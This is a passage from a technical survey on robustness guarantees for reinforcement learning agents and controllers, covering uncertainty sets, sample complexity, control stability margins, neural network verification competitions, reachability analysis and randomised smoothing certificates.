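| 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

A chi-square or KL set never includes a transition that has zero probability under the nominal model. If the robot never fell while its designers collected data, and they estimate the probability of a fall as zero, the guarantee does not cover falls.

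The radius can be chosen to account for sampling error. The policy achieves at least its worst-case value whenever the true model is in the set, so if the set contains the true model with a probability of at least 95 per cent, this guarantee holds with at least that probability. By Hoeffding's inequality, a probability estimated from 1,000 observations is within 0.043 of the true value with 95 per cent confidence. For 100 state-action pairs with two outcomes each, and 1,000 observations of each pair, the radius must be 0.064 to cover all the estimates at once with the same confidence. Four times as much data halves these radii.

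Such a radius doesn't cover later changes in the environment. No amount of data collected in summer can show how slippery the roads are in winter. Designers have to decide on other grounds which changes to include, or choose the radius by trial and error.

Panaganti and Kalathil tried 16 radii in FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses ice with holes in it. They tested each policy over 1,000 games in which random actions replaced 10 to 50 per cent of the agent's own. The policy for a total-variation radius of 1.2 won most often. But by their definition total variation can't exceed 1, so a set with this radius would contain every possible model, and every policy would have the same worst case. Their experiment may have left out the factor of one half in that definition. Even if it did, choosing a radius by test scores doesn't give it a confidence level.

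The set of allowed models doesn't need a sharp boundary. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu et al., 2025) also studies a version in which the adversary may choose any model but incurs a penalty at each step, equal to β times the distance from the nominal model. If the policy's value in this game is v, its expected reward under any model is at least v minus β times the expected total distance over an episode, so the guarantee weakens gradually as the environment departs from the nominal model. With v = 50 and β = 20, an expected total distance of 0.5 leaves a guarantee of 40.

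### How many samples learning requires

Panaganti and Kalathil's method first estimates the nominal model with a simulator that can start from any state, and then solves the robust Bellman equation. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions and ε the permitted shortfall from the best robust value. For total variation, their bound on the number of samples is of the order of

S²A / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²)

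compared with SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) for the best methods that ignore robustness. With 20 states and γ = 0.9, the first expression is 200 times the second. If there are five actions, rewards of at most 1 per step and ε = 1, the full formula requires about 20 billion samples for 90 per cent confidence. For KL sets, the bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ).

These are upper bounds, and Panaganti and Kalathil did not know whether the extra samples were necessary. Shi and colleagues showed in 2023 that, for total variation sets, robust learning requires no more samples than ordinary learning, apart from logarithmic factors. For chi-square sets, it can require far more. The shape of the set therefore affects how many samples learning requires as well as which changes the guarantee covers.

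Learning is harder without a simulator that can start in any state. He et al. consider an agent that can collect data only by acting in the training environment, where a state that is common after deployment may be rare. For example, a bridge might be icy on one trip in a million during training but on one in ten after deployment. The agent would need about a million training trips to encounter the icy bridge once, and many more to learn how to cross it.

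He and colleagues measure this problem with the *supremal visitation ratio*, which reflects how much more often the agent may visit a state under a permitted change than in training. In the bridge example, the ratio is 100,000. They prove that learning must get harder as this ratio grows, and can become exponentially hard if the ratio has no limit. Their algorithm, ORBIT, encourages exploration by adding a bonus to the estimated value of actions it has rarely tried. Its total regret, measured against the best robust policy, grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Their lower bounds show that the regret's dependence on the ratio and the number of episodes is the best possible.

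Earlier methods for this setting avoided the difficulty by assuming that the environment has "fail states", which give no reward and lead only to one another. With a total-variation set, the worst change is then always to raise the probability of failure. The agent doesn't need to learn how to act in the fail states, because no action there makes a difference. The assumption suits a robot that breaks when it falls, but not a car that has to keep driving on ice.

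### What a non-robust policy can lose

Panaganti and Kalathil also prove that a policy designed only for the nominal model can perform much worse than a robust one. For some sets of just two models, its worst-case value is lower by at least c/(1 − γ), where c is a positive constant. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, no value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), so they conclude that the non-robust policy can be "as bad as a random policy".

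The example in the proof is less dramatic. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible value is 100. The non-robust policy earns 98 under the nominal model and −0.5 under the other. The robust policy earns 0 under both, so it gives up 98 to avoid a loss of 0.5. The constant c is only 0.005.

A simpler example supports their conclusion better. Suppose taking a bridge yields a reward of 1 per step under the nominal model and 0 if the bridge has collapsed, while taking a road yields 0.99 per step in either case. The non-robust policy takes the bridge, for a total value of 100 under the nominal model and 0 in the worst case. The robust policy takes the road, for a total value of 99 in both cases. It therefore gives up 1 under the nominal model and gains 99 in the worst case. A designer should compare both figures before choosing a robust policy, since the worst-case value alone does not show how much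 nominal value the policy gives up.

Panaganti and Kalathil also tested policies in a betting game. They trained the agent with a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. As they lowered this probability, the ordinary policy's share of wins fell sharply, and the robust policy did consistently better.

### When the agent's action is replaced

A change in the dynamics can also come from the agent's own actuators, as when a motor fails or a patient doesn't take a prescribed drug. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, assume that an adversary replaces the agent's action with probability ρ at each step. Let Q(s, a) be the value of carrying out action a in state s and then continuing under the same conditions. The robust value is

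V(s) = (1 − ρ)·max over a of Q(s, a) + ρ·min over b of Q(s, b).

If braking is worth 10, accelerating is worth 0 and ρ is 0.1, the agent should brake, which guarantees a value of 9. There is always an optimal deterministic policy.

Learning this kind of robustness takes little extra data. For small ε, the algorithm of Liu and colleagues needs about SAH³/ε² episodes, where H is the number of steps per episode. This matches the lower bound for learning without an adversary, up to logarithmic factors. The adversary can only use actions available to the agent, so the algorithm can try them during training.

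Small values of ρ still matter in long tasks because the risk compounds, just as small losses per sub-goal do. If any wrong action is fatal and ρ is 0.01, no policy can guarantee more than a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 steps.

### Stability margins in control theory

Control engineers also ask how far a real system may differ from its model. Their most basic requirement is stability, meaning that the system returns to its target after a small disturbance. The linear-quadratic regulator is a standard controller that minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared control effort.

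In the simplest case, the deviation x obeys dx/dt = ax + u, where u is the control. If a is positive, the deviation grows unless the controller acts. Let q be the weight on squared deviations relative to squared effort. The best control is u = −Kx, with K = a + √(a² + q). If the actuator delivers m times the force that the controller requests, the deviation obeys

dx/dt = (a − mK)x

and shrinks whenever m is above a/K. Since K is at least 2a, every m above ½ is safe, whatever the values of a and q.

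Safonov and Athans proved in 1977 that regulators for systems with many variables have similar margins, given a standard form of the cost function. Each actuator's strength may fall to half its nominal value or rise without limit. Alternatively, its response may lag by up to 60 degrees of phase (a sixth of a cycle).

These guarantees require exact measurements of the whole state. If the sensors are noisy or measure only some variables, engineers usually add a Kalman filter, which estimates the state from the measurements. The combination, called an LQG controller, has the lowest average cost for the nominal model if the noise is Gaussian. "Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators" (Doyle, 1978) showed that LQG controllers have no guaranteed stability margins.

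Doyle's example has two variables, with dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ and dx₂/dt = x₂ + u, plus noise. A sensor measures only x₁. The regulator's gain is f = 2 + √(4 + q) and the filter's gain is d = 2 + √(4 + σ), where σ is the strength of the disturbances relative to the sensor noise. If the actuator delivers m times the requested force, stability requires both

1 + (1 − m)df > 0 and d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0.

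With q = σ = 60, both gains are 10. The system is then unstable if m exceeds 1.01 or falls below 0.92, so an actuator just over 1 per cent stronger than expected destabilises it. With exact measurements of both variables, the same regulator would be stable for every m above 0.2. Raising q and σ brings both limits arbitrarily close to 1.

Doyle's result rules out a margin that holds for every LQG controller, but a particular controller may still have a large margin, which an engineer can calculate. The regulator's guarantee covers changes in actuator strength or lag, but not every error in how the model's variables influence one another. Its unlimited upper margin disappears if a computer updates the control only at intervals. Proving that a policy is optimal for one model, or robust to one class of changes, therefore does not show that it is robust to another class.

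*H-infinity control*, which control theorists developed in the 1980s, includes the model error in the design problem. It treats the controlled system as a map from a disturbance w to an error z. The system's gain g is the largest ratio of the size of z to the size of w, where a signal's size is the square root of its squared values summed over time. The controller has to make g small. For a linear system, g is the largest factor by which the system amplifies a steady oscillation of any frequency.

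The small-gain theorem, which George Zames published in 1966, uses this ratio to guarantee stability despite errors in the model. Suppose the difference between the real system and its model is a second box, Δ, which takes z as input and feeds w back into the first box. If both boxes are stable and the product of their gains is below 1, the whole loop is stable. With g = 4 and a gain of 0.2 for Δ, a signal is at most 0.8 times its original size after one trip round the loop and 0.64 times after two. The sum of the original signal and all its returns never exceeds five times the original.

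The guarantee covers every stable Δ with a gain below 0.25, even if it is nonlinear or changes over time. One of the boxes can also contain a neural network, as long as its gain has a proven bound.

This breadth has a drawback similar to that of rectangularity. Two motors that share a battery weaken together, but a bound on the overall gain of Δ also allows one to weaken while the other grows stronger. The theorem may therefore fail to certify a controller that would withstand every change that can actually occur. Engineers can describe such links in the model of Δ, but computing the exact margin is then NP-hard in general, so they usually compute bounds on it instead.

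## Proving bounds on a trained network and its closed loop

To apply the small-gain theorem to a neural network, one must first prove a bound on the network. The proof uses the network's weights, which are fixed after training, and a box of observations, in which every reading lies within a stated error of its nominal value. The simplest useful result is that the agent takes the same action for every observation in the box.

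### Intervals through a small network

Most verification methods deal with networks built from ReLU units. Such a unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs ReLU(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. As a toy example, take a driving policy that observes the car's speed x₁ and the closeness of the nearest obstacle x₂, both in scaled units. It brakes whenever the lead of "brake" over "continue" is positive, and this lead is

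m = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.3.

Suppose the nominal readings are x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, and each may be wrong by up to 0.2. Interval propagation works out the range of each quantity in turn:

1. x₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.7.
2. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 1.1 and 1.9, and the difference x₁ − x₂ between 0.1 and 0.9.
3. Both ranges are positive, so the ReLU units leave them as they are.
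4. The lead is at least 1.1 − 0.9 − 0.3 = −0.1.

The bound is negative, so the procedure returns "not verified", even though the policy always brakes. Both units pass on their inputs unchanged here, so m = 2x₂ − 0.3, which is at least 0.3.

The procedure loses precision because it bounds each unit separately, although both depend on the same x₁. To reach −0.1, the speed would have to be 0.8 in the first unit and 1.2 in the second. The same happens with ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) for x between 0 and 1. The true value is always 0, but each term ranges from 0 to 1, so the interval for the difference is −1 to 1. In a deep network, these losses build up from layer to layer. The advantage of intervals is that computing them takes little more work than running the network twice.

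### Lines instead of intervals

CROWN, a method that Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, keeps track of how each quantity depends on the observation. It does so by enclosing each ReLU unit between two straight lines. With a sensor error of 0.3 in the driving example, it works as follows:

1. Find a range from l to u for the input of each unit. Here the ranges are 0.9 to 2.1 for the sum and −0.1 to 1.1 for the difference.
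2. If a range is entirely positive, replace the unit with its input, and if it is entirely negative, replace it with 0. Otherwise the unit is *unstable*. Its output then lies below the line u(z − l)/(u − l) and above the line αz, for any slope α between 0 and 1.
3. Work backwards from the lead and substitute a line for each unstable unit, choosing the one that makes the result a lower bound. The second unit has a minus sign, so it needs its upper line. This gives m ≥ 0.083x₁ + 1.917x₂ − 0.392.
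4. Find the smallest value of this expression in the box. It is 0.05, at x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.2.

The bound is positive, which certifies that the car brakes for every permitted error.

| Sensor error | True smallest lead | Interval bound | Linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | −0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.33 | 0.04 | −0.62 | −0.04 |
| 0.36 | −0.02 | −0.74 | −0.13 |

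Linear bounds are exact when every unit is stable. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) with x between 0 and 1, they give x − x = 0. If x can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, both units are unstable and the bounds depend on the slope α. The original CROWN sets α to 0 or 1, and either choice gives bounds of −1 and 1, the same as interval bounds. Setting α = ½ narrows them to −½ and ½. A later version, α-CROWN, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent.

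No choice of slopes does better than ½ in this example. At x = 0, the lines allow each unit to output anything from 0 to ½, so the first may output ½ while the second outputs 0. The same limit applies to every method that encloses each unit separately in a convex set, one that contains the whole segment between any two of its points. In 2019, Hadi Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds that a broad family of such relaxations can give, and found that a large gap remained between those bounds and the results of actual attacks. They called this a convex relaxation barrier.

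Matthew Mirman, Maximilian Baader and Martin Vechev proved in 2021 that for any network that classifies just three points, interval propagation fails to prove some true property of those points. In 2020, they had proved that for any continuous function, some ReLU network approximates it and has nearly exact interval bounds. The two results don't conflict because the 2020 theorem allows a small error. How easily one can certify an agent therefore depends on the particular network as well as on what it computes.

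### Splitting into cases

Branch-and-bound removes the remaining slack by considering the two states of an unstable unit separately. With a sensor error of 0.33, the linear lower bound on the driving policy's m is −0.04. If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, then m = 2x₂ − 0.3 ≥ 0.04. If x₁ − x₂ < 0, then m = x₁ + x₂ − 0.3 ≥ 0.54. Both bounds are positive, so the policy always brakes.

With an error of 0.36, the first case gives a lead of −0.02. The observation x₁ = 0.64, x₂ = 0.14 has exactly this lead, so it is a counterexample. In larger networks, the procedure splits only the cases that remain undecided and stops when it has proved all of them or found a violation.

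The bound for the second case above did not use the condition that x₁ is less than x₂. β-CROWN uses such conditions without solving a separate optimisation problem for each case. Since x₁ − x₂ is negative in this case, adding β(x₁ − x₂) to m, with β ≥ 0, cannot increase it, so the smallest value of the sum is a valid lower bound on m. With β = 1, the sum is 2x₁ − 0.3, which is at least 1.04.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines these methods. It optimises the slopes, splits cases, and computes many bounds in parallel on a graphics processor. It also adds *cutting planes*, which are constraints that link several units and so avoid the limit on treating each unit separately. For small networks it can use an exact solver. Extensions cover smooth functions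 such as sine, and transformers, the type of network used in current language models.

### What is decidable

Branch-and-bound can always finish on a ReLU network because each of the network's k units is either on or off, which gives at most 2ᵏ cases. In each case the network is linear, and standard methods give an exact answer. But a network with 300 units can have about 10⁹⁰ cases. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a violating input is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time on some networks.

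A benchmark in the competition shows where the difficulty comes from. Edoardo Manino turned 100 logical formulas into networks with one hidden layer. Each formula is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". The network's first output reaches 1 only if all the conditions hold, and its second output is positive unless every input value is exactly 0 or 1. An input that gives a first output of 1 and a second output of at most 0 therefore satisfies the formula. Such an input is quick to check once found, but a proof that none exists may have to cover a huge number of cases.

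Checking arbitrary programs is a harder problem. By Rice's theorem, from 1953, no procedure can decide for every program whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. For example, suppose an agent first runs some program P and then drives safely. The agent drives safely only if P finishes, so a procedure that could decide whether each agent drives safely could also decide whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for all programs.

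The theorem doesn't apply to ReLU networks because a network performs the same fixed number of operations on every input, so it cannot run an arbitrary program to completion before it acts. The theorem also doesn't rule out sound but incomplete certifiers, even for arbitrary programs, since a certifier may return no certificate for an agent it cannot analyse.

*The Relativity of AGI* defines artificial general intelligence by a list of conditions on an agent's performance, learning and robustness. In Theorem 7.1, Majumdar uses Rice's theorem to argue that no computable procedure can certify these conditions soundly and completely. However, Rice's theorem concerns all programs, while the definition covers only agents that stay within a resource budget. The argument fails because an agent that first runs an arbitrary program might exceed that budget.

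The theorem is false as stated. All of its assumptions can hold when there are ten tasks of five steps each, finitely many possible observations, and a limit of a million computing steps per episode for every agent. A certifier can then run an agent through every possible history, calculate its performance and check each condition. This may take a very long time, but it always ends.

Questions about a closed loop over unlimited time are undecidable in general, although particular loops may still have proofs. Suppose an agent with unlimited memory acts forever. At each step it runs a program P for one more step, and it starts to misbehave once P has finished. Its work per action stays small, but deciding whether it ever misbehaves means deciding whether P finishes, which no algorithm can do for every program. A ReLU network can also behave this way if its output feeds back into its input.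 Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in the 1990s that such networks can simulate any program if they compute with exact fractions.

Majumdar also concludes that an AI system can't base its self-improvement on certifying its own generality. This wouldn't follow even if the theorem were true. The system would only need a certifier that approves some good successors and no bad ones, and it could restrict itself to successors the certifier can handle.

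### Competition results for single networks

VNN-COMP compares verifiers every year on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025, with 16 benchmarks in the regular track and nine in an extended one. In 2026, there were 13 tools, and the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit.

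α,β-CROWN came first and solved 3,164 instances, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its authors wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108. The table shows the winner's results on four benchmarks.

| What the networks do | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Time limit | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise aircraft on turns (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
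| Certify the safety of simple control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | About 90 s | 12 of 12 |
| Generate road images and estimate distances from them | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 17 min on average | 20 of 21 |
| Sort small photographs into 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |

The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Verifiers did well on image generators with up to 68 million parameters because only five inputs vary, which lets the verifiers divide the input box instead of the units. The largest network, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, but some of its properties allow only one pixel to change. The results for small photographs come from deliberately hard cases, because the benchmark leaves out those that plain CROWN can prove.

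Verifiers have improved considerably on the ACAS Xu networks. The first attempts to verify these networks took between seconds and days per property, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances within the 116-second limit. Case splitting accounts for much of this result. SuperSimple, a baseline that searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting, proved only 54 of the 139 true properties.

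Verifiers still leave some properties undecided, even for networks trained specifically for certification. Ladner and colleagues report a test of six such image classifiers on 60,000 properties, in which α,β-CROWN left 5 per cent undecided with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2/255, the standard network had a certified accuracy of 66.0 per cent and a wider one 60.3 per cent. But the verifier timed out on 6.6 per cent of the properties for the standard network and 14.3 per cent for the wider one. The true robust accuracy is therefore between 66.0 and 72.6 per cent for the standard network and between 60.3 and 74.6 per cent for the wider one, so the wider network may be the more robust of the two.

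Training these networks to be provably robust also makes them less accurate. The standard network classified 83.5 per cent of unperturbed images correctly, compared with 57.2 per cent for the network trained to be provably robust to changes of up to 8/255. The robust network's certified accuracy was 35.5 per cent.

The organisers award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one. They recorded one wrong answer for α,β-CROWN, none for Vibecheck, 58 for nnenum, 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for Agate. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples, and Agate's author reports that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid.

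A low count of wrong answers is weak evidence that a tool is sound. The right answer to most instances isn't known in advance, so a false proof usually goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox, for example, searches for violations by sampling inputs and may report that a property holds when it finds none. Its author describes these results as unsound, yet the organisers credited the tool with 204 of them and recorded only two wrong answers. To catch such errors, two benchmarks include instances with known answers or hidden counterexamples. The organisers also want tools eventually to produce proofs that other programs can check. Even a correct proof may assume exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds its numbers.

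### From one step to a whole episode

Around 2019, researchers began to use these bounds for reinforcement learning agents. Björn Lütjens, Michael Everett and Jonathan How studied an agent whose network estimates the value Q(s, a) of each action. Their method computes a lower bound on Q for each action over all the states the observation could have come from, and the agent takes the action with the highest lower bound. If Q lies between 6 and 9 for braking and between 2 and 10 for continuing, the agent brakes. The bounds apply only to the network's estimate of the reward, which may be wrong.

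Zhang and colleagues supplied a theory for whole episodes in 2020 with the state-adversarial decision process, in which an adversary shows the agent any state ŝ from the permitted set B(s). For a fixed policy π, the worst-case value satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ π(a | ŝ) · p(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

where the sum runs over all actions a and next states s′. The policy reacts to the false state ŝ, while the reward and the next state depend on the true state s. If there are few states, one can solve this equation exactly. For agents that play from images, Zhang and colleagues instead used linear bounds during training to discourage changes of action, and reported the share of steps at which they could certify the action.

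A high share of certified steps does not bound the reward for the episode. If the agent keeps its nominal action in every state it could reach without perturbation, the adversary cannot change the reward. But if 99 per cent of steps have a certificate, an episode of 100 steps contains one uncertified step on average. The adversary can wait for that step, change the action and lead the agent into states that the test never visited. Those states may have no certificates, or their certificates may show only that the agent reliably takes a bad action.

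An agent with continuous actions has no such exact protection. Any small error in a car's position can slightly alter the steering angle, so a guarantee for the episode has to bound how much these errors accumulate.

### Reachable sets

Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the agent could be in at each step. It begins with the set of possible initial states, bounds the policy's actions over that set, uses the dynamics to bound the next states, and repeats. Enlarging the set of observations the policy may receive accounts for sensor errors. If none of the computed sets contains an unsafe state, the agent is safe for the steps computed.

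The same loss of precision as in ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) can make the bounds from this calculation too loose to be useful. Suppose a policy corrects a tenth of the deviation x at each step, so its action is u = −0.1x and the next deviation is x + u = 0.9x. The true range shrinks by 10 per cent per step. If the calculation treats x and u as independent intervals, it adds their widths, and the computed range grows by 10 per cent per step. After 50 steps, the computed range is about 117 times its initial width, while the true range has shrunk to about 0.5 per cent of it.

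To avoid this, verifiers use sets that record how the quantities depend on each other. A *zonotope* describes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. If x = 2 + 0.5e, then u = −0.2 − 0.05e, and their sum is exactly 1.8 + 0.45e. Nonlinear dynamics still introduce some error at each step. Polynomial zonotopes and Taylor models keep this error smaller by also including products and powers of the unknowns.

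*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the results of a friendly competition for such methods. Four tools were tested on the same 12 benchmarks as the year before. The controllers are tiny by current standards, for example five layers of 20 units or two layers of 256, and the systems have between two and 12 state variables. Most tasks last a few seconds, but balancing a pole on a cart takes 500 control steps.

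One of the tools, CORA, proved 14 of its 23 instances, found violations in seven and left two undecided. Its run times ranged from 0.03 seconds to nearly seven minutes. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, it proved that the aircraft stays clear if it is initially descending at 19.5 feet per second, and found near-collisions at 25.5 and 28.5. At 22.5, the result depends on how strongly the pilot responds to the system's advice, which tests at a few speeds might have missed.

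In the spacecraft docking benchmark, the simulated flights looked stable, but CORA's computed set "explodes over time" and the tool could not verify the speed limit over 40 seconds. This may be partly because the initial set includes speeds within 2 per cent of the limit, so even a slight overestimate prevents a proof. For the pole on the cart, CORA needed an initial set with 40 per cent of the original range in each of four dimensions, or 2.6 per cent of the original volume.

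Training a controller on whole sets of states instead of single states can make it much easier to verify. The navigation benchmark has two controllers that steer a robot around an obstacle, one trained this way and one with standard training. CORA verified the set-trained controller in 2.3 seconds and the standard one in 412 seconds, after repeatedly splitting the initial set. In the double-pendulum benchmark, however, CORA found a violation for the controller labelled "more robust", which had to satisfy tighter limits than the "less robust" one.

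### Lyapunov and barrier functions

A reachability proof covers a fixed number of steps. A proof for unlimited time has to find a condition that holds now and that every step preserves. Let f(x) be the next state when the agent follows its policy in state x. A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to each state, somewhat like the height of a ball in a bowl, and proves that the system returns to a target state x* if

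- V(x*) = 0 and V(x) > 0 in every other state, and
- V(f(x)) < V(x) for every state other than x* in the region where V(x) ≤ c.

If V and f are continuous and the region is closed and bounded, the system never leaves the region and approaches the target. For the policy with f(x) = 0.9x, V(x) = x² meets both conditions because each step multiplies V by 0.81.

A barrier function proves safety without requiring the system to settle anywhere. It is a function B that satisfies three conditions:

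- B(x) ≤ 0 in every initial state.
- B(x) > 0 in every unsafe state.
- Whenever B(x) ≤ 0, B(f(x)) ≤ 0 as well.

An agent that starts with B(x) ≤ 0 therefore never reaches an unsafe state. This guarantee also covers sensor errors if the third condition holds for every permitted error. Suppose the policy misreads the deviation by e, with |e| ≤ 0.5, so that the next state is 0.9x − 0.1e. The function B(x) = |x| − 0.5 works, because a deviation of at most 0.5 leads to one of at most 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5. A deviation that starts within 0.5 therefore stays within 0.5, even with a worst-case error at every step.

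A verifier checks each condition for only one step, so errors cannot build up over time. But it must check that step over the whole region, which takes far more computation as the number of state variables grows. Dividing each variable's range into ten parts gives 100 boxes for two variables and a trillion for 12. Lyapunov conditions are also hard to check near the target, where the decrease in V approaches zero and any slack in the bounds makes the proof fail. Researchers therefore often leave out a small neighbourhood of the target and prove only that the system reaches that neighbourhood.

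To find a suitable V or B, many researchers now train a second network and then verify it, often using the counterexamples to train it further. VNN-COMP's control benchmark contains 12 problems of this kind, with the dynamics, the policy and the proposed safety function combined into one network. Three tools solved all 12. They proved six of the functions valid and found counterexamples for the other six, so a trained function is no evidence of safety until it passes verification.

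Another VNN-COMP benchmark concerns the Lyapunov stability of a controller for a quadrotor drone. It approximates the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small ReLU network, which makes the problem easier for verifiers. A proof applies to the real quadrotor only if someone also bounds the approximation error and shows that V still decreases when the next state is off by up to that bound.

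## Certificates from random noise and voting

Unlike the proofs in the previous section, randomised smoothing requires neither the network's weights nor, for a closed loop, the equations that govern the environment. The agent adds random noise to its observations, its designers measure how often it succeeds, and a theorem bounds how far an adversary can lower its success rate. A related method protects against corrupted training data by having several policies vote.

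### How far a shift can move a frequency

Suppose an agent adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number it observes, and then succeeds with probability p. An adversary who changes the observation by a Euclidean distance B moves the centre of the noisy observations but not their spread. The old and new distributions overlap, so an outcome common under one can't be very rare under the other.

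To find the exact limit, imagine the most fragile agent that still succeeds with probability p. It succeeds on the noisy observations that the shift makes rarer and fails on those that the shift makes more common. For two Gaussians with the same spread, how much rarer a point becomes depends only on its position along the direction of the shift. The most fragile agent therefore succeeds on one side of a flat boundary and fails on the other. The boundary lies Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the original centre, and the shift uses up B/σ of them. Any agent's probability of success after the shift is therefore at least

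Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ(z) is again the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the agent still succeeds with probability at least 0.78 if B is 0.25, 0.61 if B is 0.5, and 0.24 if B is 1. The formula does not include the network's size or the number of inputs. It follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 theorem in statistics. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter used the formula in 2019 to certify image classifiers.

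The guarantee holds only if the adversary chooses the shift before the agent draws the noise. Otherwise the adversary could wait for noise that brings the observation close to a failure, then add the shift needed to cause it. By the isoperimetric inequality that limits how far typical inputs can lie from errors, the same formula would then give an upper bound on the probability of success instead of a lower bound. With B = 0.5 in the example above, the agent would succeed at most 61 per cent of the time.

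### Adversaries who react to earlier steps

In Kumar and colleagues' policy smoothing, the agent adds fresh noise to each observation. The bound would apply directly only if the adversary fixed every perturbation in advance. One could then join all the observations in an episode into one list of numbers and treat the perturbations as a single shift of that list.

A real adversary can watch the agent. Suppose the noise in the first step makes a car swerve. An adversary who sees the swerve learns something about the noise and can choose to attack the second observation only if the car swerved. The second perturbation then depends on noise the agent has already drawn. The noisy observations no longer follow a shifted copy of the original Gaussian, so the comparison of two distributions with the same spread no longer applies.

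Kumar and colleagues repair the proof by first showing that an adversary gains nothing by acting at random, because it could instead use whichever of its random choices does the most damage. They then work backwards from the end of the episode. Once everything up to some step is fixed, the worst-case damage from the remaining perturbations depends on their combined length, not their direction. An adversary that uses its whole remaining budget at that step can therefore do as much damage as one that keeps some for later.

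Repeating this argument back to the first step leaves an adversary that uses the whole budget on the first number of the first observation. This is a fixed shift, so the original formula holds. An adversary may still do better against a particular agent by reacting to earlier steps, but the bound already covers this case.

The budget B covers the whole episode. A perturbation of length 0.05 at each of 100 steps has a total length of 0.05 × √100 = 0.5, which lowers the guarantee in the example from 0.9 to 0.61. Over 1,000 steps, the total length is 1.58 and the guarantee falls to 0.03.

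"Success" can be any event that the episode decides, such as a total reward of at least 10. Applying the formula to every possible reward threshold and combining the results gives a bound on the average reward. Suppose the total reward is always 0, 10 or 20, and that it reaches 10 with probability 0.9 and 20 with probability 0.5. The nominal average is 14. With σ = 0.5 and B = 0.25, the two probabilities can fall to 0.78 and 0.31 at worst, which guarantees an average of at least 10.9. If total rewards follow a normal distribution, the guaranteed average lies B/σ standard deviations below the nominal one, so if two agents have the same nominal average, the one whose rewards vary less has the higher guarantee.

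For Pong, the bounds exceeded an undefended agent's score under attack in a version that ends after one point, or about 100 steps, but not in a full game, which continues until one player has 21 points. Kumar and colleagues explain that their formula allows for environments in which one early perturbation ruins everything afterwards, whereas each point in Pong begins almost afresh. The method can't take advantage of this because it makes no assumptions about the environment.

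### Single actions or total reward

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, certify individual actions as well as total reward. Their agent estimates the value of each action, averages the estimate over many noisy copies of the observation, and takes the action with the highest average. These averages change slowly as the observation changes, so a clear lead can't vanish at once. Let q₁ and q₂ be the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled so that the lowest possible value is 0 and the highest is 1. The agent takes the same action under every perturbation of length up to

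r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)).

Suppose values range from 0 to 10, with an average of 8 for braking and 5 for continuing. With σ = 0.5, the car brakes under any perturbation up to 0.21. If values could range up to 100, the same averages would give a radius of only 0.06. The true range is usually unknown, so Wu and colleagues estimate it from sample states and clip values outside the estimate.

They also bound the total reward by limiting how fast its average can change as the perturbations grow. They acknowledge that this bound is loose. For an agent that succeeds with probability 0.9, with σ = 0.5 and a total perturbation of 0.25, it guarantees a success probability of only 0.50, while policy smoothing guarantees 0.78. Another of their methods certifies each step, then searches through the actions that remain possible to find the lowest total reward. This search can grow quickly, since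 with two possible actions at each of 20 steps it may have to consider about a million sequences.

Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023) object in *ReCePS* that CROP covers only adversaries who do not react to earlier steps. This is a fair criticism of the bound on average reward, which treats the perturbations as a fixed sequence. But it doesn't affect the certificates for single actions, which hold for every perturbation within the radius, however the adversary chose it.

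ReCePS starts from a limit on how much the adversary can change the probabilities of whole episodes. It then finds the lowest average reward among all distributions within that limit. This minimisation is a convex optimisation problem, so it is quick to solve. In Cartpole, the calculation took 0.016 seconds for each budget, compared with 0.039 seconds for policy smoothing.

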